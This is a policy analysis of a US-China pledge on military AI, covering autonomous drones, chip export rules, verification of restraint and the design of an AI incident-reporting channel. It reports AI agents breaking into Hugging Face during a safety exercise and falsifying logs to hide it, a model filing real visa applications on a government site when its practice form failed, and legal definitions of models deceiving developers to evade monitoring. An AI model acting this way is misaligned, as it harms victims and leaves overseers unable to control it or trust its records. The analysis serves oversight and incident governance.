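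Cyber operations are the biggest gap. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. If American officials interpret the Shenzhen pledge through this policy, the pledge would not cover an AI agent that shut down a Chinese port's computers. Chinese officials might well call that shutdown a major military action. Leaving out cyber operations is odd, because AI agents broke into real networks this summer without anyone ordering them to.

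### One drone operation, several verdicts

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile missile launchers along a stretch of coast. She studies the area, checks for civilians and approves a six-hour mission by 40 armed drones. Soon after launch, the enemy jams the radio link. The drones continue as programmed, choose their own targets and hit 11 vehicles without anyone approving the individual strikes.

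| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No major operation launched without a human | Pass | She ordered the launch |
| AI not autonomous in major actions | Unclear | It depends on whether the "action" is the mission or each strike |
| Humans involved in any decision AI makes | Fail, 11 times | The drones chose every target |

Existing American policy doesn't settle the matter either. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. Someone has to assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and determine that its use will be lawful, and then the weapon can operate on its own. On that reading, the commander complied. But *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, says that in practice commanders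 and operators must keep the ability to intervene and override the system, which she lost when the link went down. The first reading seems closer to the directive, which probably wouldn't define out-of-the-loop weapons so carefully if its general rule excluded them. But if American specialists can read the same sentence so differently, Chinese officers can't be expected to guess what it means.

Restoring the link would help less than it seems. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, 40 drones will send the operator 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. She would be in the loop, but she would probably approve requests without looking at them closely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in an interview with VOA that unless someone defines which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely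 on the machine's recommendations.

The case would be worse if one of the 11 vehicles carried nuclear missiles. That single strike could be the most dangerous act of the war, since the other side might see it as an attempt to disarm them. Nobody chose that target, and a definition of "major" based on the size of the operation would not cover it.

### What American policy already allows

Read loosely, the pledge would require nothing new of the United States. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) pointed out, "contrary to a number of news reports". Such weapons are not yet in widespread development, but the reason for wanting them, according to the same primer, is that they could operate where communications have failed, as in the commander's situation above.

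The policy is also changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so a Chinese negotiator should first ask which version is in force.

Specialists disagree about how much to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants it to cover the whole "kill chain", meaning the software and procedures that lead from finding a target to striking it. This would include systems that only recommend targets, where Liao expects human judgment to erode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning but prefers a more modest revision.

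Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the American position more dependable, because a statute is harder to change than a directive. The position wouldn't become much more precise, because people could still dispute what "appropriate" means.

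Meanwhile the Pentagon is organising itself to use many more drones. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets the command's timetable, and reports on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial working capability by 1 October. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" but does not mention human judgment.

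The command doesn't exist yet. Vincent writes that Congress must authorize it, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can establish it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The article is probably right, since it cites the statute and the precedent of Space Command in 2019. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and senators could ask the nominee about the drone case under oath.

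None of this breaks the Shenzhen pledge, because a military can buy thousands of drones and still have people choose the targets. But a drone costs more to use if it needs its own operator and a radio link that survives jamming. This gives the command a financial reason to reduce human control, because its mission also includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

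### What China has said

China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have to rely on diplomatic papers and what they can learn about the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's diplomats urge caution, while Liao says the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. These positions are compatible, but a general who wants to decide faster has a reason to remove people from the process, because they are usually the slowest part of it.

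The most revealing Chinese text is a 2018 position paper for the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. In it, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. To count, a weapon would have to operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and teach itself abilities its makers didn't expect. The 40 drones don't fit this definition, because they stop after six hours and attack only one kind of target, so a Chinese delegate could sincerely support "human control" and still approve of the whole operation.

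In the same expert group, the United States has preferred the term "human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control. The two governments therefore use different words for standards that might permit much the same weapons. Xi refers to human control, the Pentagon to human judgment, and Bessent to humans being involved, which sounds like the weakest of the three. An agreement on common terms would have to specify whether these three are equivalent.

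China's record at international meetings is a limited guide to its intentions. In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a "blueprint" that mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later Xi agreed to that principle with Biden in Lima. Beijing evidently objected to the document or the setting, not the principle, which is a reason to seek a bilateral text even if China won't sign a multilateral one.

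### Why outsiders can hardly check

Human control is harder to verify than the number of missiles, which an inspector can count. A satellite photograph of a drone on a runway won't show whether a person or a program will choose its targets. The same drone may be able to work either way, and an operator could change the setting an hour before take-off. Even limits on AI development can be checked partly through physical traces, such as large data centres, but a change from on the loop to out of the loop may leave only a line in a log. The log's owner would keep it secret, because it would also reveal tactics, and could alter it before showing it to anyone.

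Americans find it hard to check their own military. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described in October how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's own principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But if officials inside a project don't know whether anyone will monitor it, a foreign government has little chance of finding out. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the Pentagon what safeguards protected civilians in host countries from autonomous weapons.

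An attack might eventually provide evidence, for instance if investigators recovered a drone with its software intact, but by then the two countries might be at war. The crisis memorandum their militaries are negotiating could help them talk after an accidental strike, but neither side could prove over the phone that a human had or hadn't ordered it.

The pledge may still have value, even though it is hard to verify. China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first is just as hard to verify, and many Americans have doubted it. Yet for decades China kept a small arsenal and is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, as a country might if it planned to use them only in retaliation. Limited money may also explain this. Still, officers plan and train according to doctrine, and a leader's stated principle can be written into it. A military lawyer who objects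 to a new weapon is in a stronger position if the president has publicly ruled it out.

For the Shenzhen pledge to work like this, it first has to reach the people who write doctrine. Good evidence from the American side would be a revised directive that mentioned the pledge, or guidance for the new command that specified who must approve a strike. The memo Vincent obtained set a 4 December deadline for sending the joint force its first guidance on the command. The Chinese equivalent would be a statement from the defence ministry or the PLA, since Xi's remarks so far have been about AI in general. If neither military publishes anything of this kind by the directive's next annual review, it would be fair to conclude that the pledge was mostly rhetoric.

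The pledge could also do harm if Washington and Beijing each assumed that the other had accepted its interpretation. An American president who believed that China had promised to keep a human in the loop might assume that Xi had ordered a strike by autonomous drones, and respond accordingly. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The exercise suggested earlier for the word "incident" would work here too, using the cases of the ship's gun, the 40 drones, the attack on the port's computers and the mistaken radar warning. Neither side would have to reveal what its weapons can do, and any case on which they disagreed would go on the agenda for the next meeting.

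## Bargaining over restraint while competing

The two governments can compare hypothetical cases without falling behind in the technology race. Agreeing to hold back a powerful model, or to train fewer of them, would set them back considerably, and each side would want to know that the other was holding back too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September's summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

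The talks are also taking place during a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and several disputes could become linked to them before then.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American AI chips, but until November they could apparently rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of these chips, partly to supply Chinese customers with computing power.

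The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November that is meant to stop this. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so a Chinese company that rents 300 H200s at each of three connected sites is over the limit.

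The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre in Johor starts renting to a Chinese developer next spring, its owner will need American permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, when the rule took effect. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt.

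A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The bureau will decide applications for the data-centre licences case by case. This is the most useful detail for a negotiator because it lets Washington tighten or relax the policy without changing the rule. Washington may also be able to use past rentals as leverage, since the bureau now maintains that they have been illegal since October 2023, according to the National Law Review. However, WilmerHale quotes earlier official advice that export rules did not cover providing computing power.

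Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry said which understanding the rule had broken, and the September texts on the AI dialogue and the incident channel don't mention chips.

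### H200 chips that Washington will sell and Beijing won't admit

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that Washington will license for China. Trump allowed sales in December 2025, and a month later the Commerce Department set the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the country (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

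By 11 May the department had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested. *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (Báo Quảng Ninh, 2026), a Vietnamese newspaper article, attributes these figures to a House committee report and says that Tencent was allotted 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. In July, however, Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

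Sales then rose for a while. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. In the interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*, Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that want to build their own chips. That explains at most part of the halt, because about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared by Beijing to enter the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

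Beijing is unlikely to make safety promises in return for more of the American chips it is turning away at the border, though many people in Washington worry about such a bargain. It might make them for newer chips or a softer rule on chip rentals, but an American negotiator would have much more trouble getting either past Congress.

Beijing may still hope that Trump will relent. Jensen Huang, who wants to keep selling to China, resigned as head of Nvidia in November. Trump helped him get his job back on 23 November, a week after the administration released the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

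### Accusations of copying

American AI companies also accuse Chinese competitors of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model large numbers of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without its developer having to repeat all the expensive research. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but American developers generally forbid customers from distilling them to build competing products.

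Outsiders can rarely check such an accusation. The best evidence is the accuser's own customer records, which it has commercial reasons to keep private, and a Chinese model that sounds like an American one may only have learned from American text on the public internet. The accusation still matters in Washington. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people there said they wanted stricter chip controls and measures against distillation so that the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down.

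The dispute also makes Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices harder. A safety test with 500 tasks, each run 300 times, produces 150,000 records of how a model behaves, and a competitor could use those records to train a rival model. If Chinese testers asked for that kind of access to an American company's best system, the company could reasonably suspect distillation. This is another reason to begin with open models, since anyone can already collect unlimited answers from them.

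### Minerals and the January deadline

China's strongest leverage is over raw materials. In December 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and military equipment. China suspended the ban in November 2025. On 24 November this year, eight days after the Americans released the chip rule, China extended the suspension to 27 January.

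The Straits Times cited American government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. Although China has extended the suspension of its export ban, it still bars exports of these materials to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters also still need licences. Beijing could therefore slow shipments to civilian buyers without formally ending the suspension.

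The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Beijing asked Washington to return to consultations and reserved the right to respond.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 in Miami |
| January 2027 | The new Congress takes office |
| 10 January | The truce expires, including tariff relief and China's pause on further rare-earth controls |
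| 19 January | Public comments on the chip rule close |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the minerals ban ends |
| 17 February | Existing data centres must have licences to keep serving Chinese customers (90 days from 19 November) |

The two governments set up a Board of Trade to handle some of this, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). However, the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no start date for the negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times).

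### Should the AI talks be part of a trade deal?

Either government could use these disputes as leverage in the AI talks, or the reverse. Neither government is known to have proposed any of the possible bargains below.

| Dispute | How a government could use it | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Washington grants more licences if Beijing accepts a duty to report incidents, or Beijing stays away from the talks until the rule is softened | The new Congress is likely to want tighter controls |
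| H200 sales | Washington offers more chips for a safety promise | Beijing is refusing the chips already on offer |
| Distillation | Washington threatens sanctions against Chinese developers, and Beijing offers to police them | The two sides can't easily agree on who copied what |
| Minerals | Beijing threatens to restore the ban unless chip controls go on the AI agenda | It would wreck a truce that Beijing also wants |
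| The truce | Either side makes renewal depend on an AI agreement | Officials might sign vague words on AI to meet a trade deadline |

The argument for linking the subjects is that AI safety alone gives negotiators little to exchange. A Chinese official asked for a substantial concession will want something in return, and since Geneva, China has wanted relief from technology restrictions. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested a gentler version to Ng, saying both sides may want to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust before they tackle AI and chips.

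But linking makes the talks easier to wreck. In the invented example of three American factions, adding chips to a voluntary warning channel turned a deal that everyone accepted into one that only the business faction wanted. A linked channel would also be least reliable when relations were worst. Beijing has suspended talks with Washington over unrelated disputes before. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory the day after the truce collapses. If Beijing treats warnings as favours to exchange for tariff cuts, its officials may decide that the Americans haven't earned one.

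The two governments have mostly kept trade and security apart this autumn. Their naval working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, two days after Washington released the chip rule, according to The Korea Times. Trump and Xi discussed AI in the same week, and Beijing then extended the minerals suspension. But nobody has confirmed that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. If it was delayed, the chip rule is one possible reason.

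Completely separating the AI talks from trade isn't realistic, since both sides gave them to their trade negotiators. Protecting the incident channel would be enough. The next joint text could commit both governments to keeping the channel open whatever happens to tariffs, chips or minerals. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. In the wider dialogue, delegates could limit their bargaining to AI, for example by offering one test design in exchange for another.

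### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead affects what each side would accept, and the published estimates measure different things.

Benchmark scores compare models on the same questions. Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure of about 3 percent is a comparison of this kind, and it makes the race look nearly even. Qian prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and says it consistently shows that China is nowhere close to catching up. She says Chinese models are always "months behind".

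Both descriptions can be true, because a small gap in scores can take months to close. If the best score on some index rises by 12 points a year and the leading Chinese model is 6 points lower, China is six months behind, even if 6 points is a small share of the total. An estimate in months is more useful to a negotiator, who can use it to judge roughly how long the leader could wait. But these comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test. If a company keeps its best system private, the real gap may be larger or smaller than the public one.

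The gap in chips is probably much longer. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in developing its own chips. He was defending the administration's controls, so he had an interest in saying this, but Qian also considers China far behind in advanced chips and memory.

She also finds that the advantages supposed to let China catch up are weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of limited use without chips to run on it. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025. On data, Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, and companies in China have little incentive to share the data they hold.

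She concludes that American anxiety about China is largely psychological, because nobody in Washington could tell her how big a lead would be enough. That is a fair criticism of the people she spoke to, but their failure to answer doesn't make the anxiety irrational. A six-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, and an official who can't see inside the other country's laboratories has some reason to want a margin for error.

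### Who wants to slow down

Some company leaders and laboratory staff have called for slower or more careful development. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Qian quotes, that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

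His limit means that American companies with a six-month lead could stop completely for six months before China drew level. At half speed, they would lose half a month of lead each month, so the lead would last a year. This assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, whether by distillation or from published research, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer.

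Trump fears that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and VOA reports that he doesn't want to share the American lead with Beijing. Even when Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, he stressed that it wouldn't stop either country from seeking a technological advantage (TechRadar).

Beijing objects to the terms. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while they pace themselves, and he supports the chip controls that would help them do it. To Beijing, this proposal keeps China behind indefinitely and lets the Americans decide how fast everyone goes. The complaints in Chinese state media are reasonable on this point, because someone can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still design a slowdown that suits their own country.

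A slowdown tied to a test might be fairer than one tied to a date. The two governments could agree that any company whose model resists shutdown in more than a set share of runs must fix the problem before going further. The leading companies would probably reach dangerous abilities first, so the rule would mostly restrain Americans at first. Beijing would accept this more readily than a freeze, but Washington would be less willing unless it could be sure that Chinese companies would stop at the same point.

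### The incentive to cheat, in numbers

A simple game shows why that assurance matters. Each government either restrains its AI development or races. Each cell lists the benefit to the United States first, then the benefit to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each get 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. But if China restrains itself, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

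Now suppose that each side has some chance of catching the other. Call the probability of detection *p*, and assume that a detected cheat ends the agreement, so that both go back to racing and get 1. A government that cheats while the other keeps its word can then expect

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Restraint is worth 3, and cheating has an expected value of 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than one third. The governments don't need perfect verification, because a detection rate of 40 percent would reduce the expected value of cheating to 2.8, below the 3 from restraint.

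The one-third figure depends entirely on the invented payoffs, and it moves a lot when they change:

| What changes | Restraint pays once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| There are false alarms: one time in ten, an honest government is wrongly accused and the agreement ends | 40% |
| Detection comes late, so the cheat keeps part of its gain and gets 2 instead of 1 | 50% |
| Mutual restraint is worth only 2 to the government that is behind | 67% |
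| Racing alone brings a decisive advantage, worth 10 | 78% |

The fourth row quantifies Beijing's objection. If a slowdown fixes China in second place, China gains less from it and would prefer to comply only if the risk of being caught cheating were higher. The last row is close to the fear in Washington that the first country to build a superintelligent system will dominate the world. An official who believes this will want nearly certain detection and will probably refuse the deal.

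The game also assumes that both governments know the payoffs and can control their own companies. It leaves out every other country and treats restraint as all or nothing. A government that expects the other to race still does best by racing, whatever the value of *p*, because holding back can earn it at most 1. So verification can't get the two governments to expect restraint from each other, though it makes mutual restraint stable once they do.

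Fear of accidents could reduce the need for verification. Suppose a government believes that racing alone carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would lower its payoff by 15. The expected loss of 1.5 reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. It would then prefer to keep its word even if nobody could check, as long as it expected the other side to do the same. This is a practical reason to spend time on the common list of risks, because officials who become convinced of the danger to their own country need less policing.

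### Ways to catch a cheat

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, is right that nobody could currently verify an agreement to slow down AI development. Three kinds of checks could change that, and they are at different stages of readiness.

Chip accounting means tracking who owns advanced chips and where they are. It is the closest to practical use, because the November rule already requires some of the paperwork. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know that the data centre serves a forbidden customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American companies that receive chips in the five listed countries must report monthly. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their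 chip imports and power use.

Inspectors could check a register of this kind without counting every chip. If 5 percent of the chips on a list were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). But sampling would not detect chips that were never on the list, such as smuggled ones or those that China makes itself. The present system also works in only one direction, giving Washington information about some Chinese customers but giving Beijing none about data centres in Texas. A bilateral agreement would require both countries to open their registers, which would expose companies' expansion plans and give each military a list of valuable targets.

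Inspecting data centres would provide better evidence but carry much greater security risks. An inspector can count chips in an afternoon, but the same chips can switch between training a new model and answering customers' questions within a day. To tell the difference, the inspector would need records of what the chips had computed and some assurance that the operator hadn't altered them. Ideally, a device would confirm that the records obeyed the rules without revealing the model or the customers' data, but no such device has been proven in an inspection between rivals. Without it, an inspection could expose the network's design, its security weaknesses and possibly the model itself, so neither government would agree to such an inspection now.

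Bucknall and colleagues considered verification research one of two areas suitable for cooperation between rivals. American and Chinese engineers could work together on a verification device in a small test centre that contains no secrets, and each team could try to cheat the other's design. They would learn a lot even if their governments never signed an agreement to slow down.

Governments can monitor each other from outside without permission. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their cooling equipment, and analysts can estimate power use, follow chip production and read job advertisements. These methods find big sites reasonably well but show little of what happens inside them. They expose few of the monitored country's secrets beyond what a rival can already collect. The monitoring country has more to lose, because it may have to reveal how it knows if it accuses its rival.

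Changes in how companies build AI are making outside monitoring harder. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of building a model, fell from 67 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026. Post-training, in which developers refine the model's abilities, rose from about 5 percent to 55. In much of post-training, a model produces answers and receives scores for them, which can look from outside like ordinary service to customers. A treaty that limited only huge pre-training runs would miss most of this work.

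Several weak checks together can be more likely to catch a violation than any one alone. If chip accounting had a 20 percent chance of catching a violation, outside monitoring 15 percent and reports from insiders 10 percent, at least one would succeed about 39 percent of the time (1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90). That is just above the one-third threshold in the simplest version of the game. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a determined cheat would try to make them fail together, for example by putting unregistered Chinese-made chips in an ordinary-looking factory with a small, loyal staff.

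## Designing the incident channel

The incident channel requires much less of the two governments than a slowdown would, since neither has to hold back a model or open a data centre to inspectors. But a warning depends on many people acting in turn. Someone at a company has to notice that an AI system has done something dangerous and tell the company's own government. An official there has to decide whether the other country needs to know, write a message and get it to the right office in time. Someone in that office then has to reply, and both sides have to work out what happened. Neither government has published anything on how this would work.

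### Detection by the company

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

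Developers are still best placed to detect most incidents, because they know what an agent was supposed to be doing. They can keep logs that the agent cannot edit, and have a person or a second system compare its activity with its task. They can't do this when someone else is running the model. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that a company that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) can see much less of how people use or misuse it. Most leading Chinese models are published this way, so a Chinese developer may be the last to learn that someone's copy of its model has attacked a power company.

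The victim can fill part of this gap, but it may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone who was running it. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, because a government might never learn that it has something to report unless the other asks. If a hospital in Ohio traced a strange intrusion to a cloud provider in Hangzhou, Washington could ask Beijing whether any Chinese company had lost track of an agent that day.

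### The report to the company's own government

Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Starting now seems more practical, because a government can already pass on the incidents it hears about.

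The most detailed American reporting duties are in state law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
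- harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion, and in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe

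New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
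| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | Enforcement from January 2027 |
| White House statement, October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Announced without penalties |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | A "relatively major" or worse cybersecurity incident, such as a leak of over 1 million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies | In force since November 2025 |

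The New York deadlines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The firm puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is less than half an hour of sales.

China's deadlines are much shorter, but the CAC wrote its measures for damaged networks, not for AI. The measures require the network's operator to report, and a Chinese developer whose agent damages somebody else's network abroad doesn't appear to have any duty under them.

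In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force has announced a duty to report, but no law backs it yet. The announcement followed an accident at Anthropic, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). During a test, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

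Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The next day the Force declared that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first published the statement. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force called this a national security obligation but did not say how it would enforce it. Yet after Jay Clayton's television interview of 17 October, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting.

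The Force has asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the process. Three federal agencies, including NIST, have published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. But Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, that bills to change this have stalled in Congress, and that the Force is not a regulator. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the state laws should survive in the meantime because the federal government generally can't override them without an act of Congress.

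A report to a state might never reach the people who answer the channel. A company could take 15 days to report an incident to California, and state officials could then decide not to pass the report to the federal government. Under the text that CounselStack reproduces, they may share it but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. New York's new AI office also has discretion over sharing.

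Congress could fix this without making companies report everything three times. Both US states can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of their own. A federal rule that required reports within 24 hours and set a lower reporting threshold would be enough.

### Incidents that no reporting duty would catch

A company could comply fully with both state laws and still keep quiet about most of the events that a foreign government would want to hear about:

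- **Most break-ins.** If an agent enters a foreign network, injures nobody and destroys less than $1 billion of property, it meets none of the first three definitions.
- **A stolen model.** Criminals could copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. Karson and Koh consider this kind of theft one of the main reasons to have a channel.
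- **A hospital shutdown without casualties.** The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. An event that endangers patients but hasn't yet injured one may not count, however imminent the danger.
- **Many small incidents with one cause.** California counts the damage from a "single incident", while European financial firms have to add up related computer failures that share a root cause, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, explain.
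- **Smaller models and other people's copies.** California encourages reports about models below its computing threshold but doesn't require them, and a user who runs a downloaded model isn't its developer.

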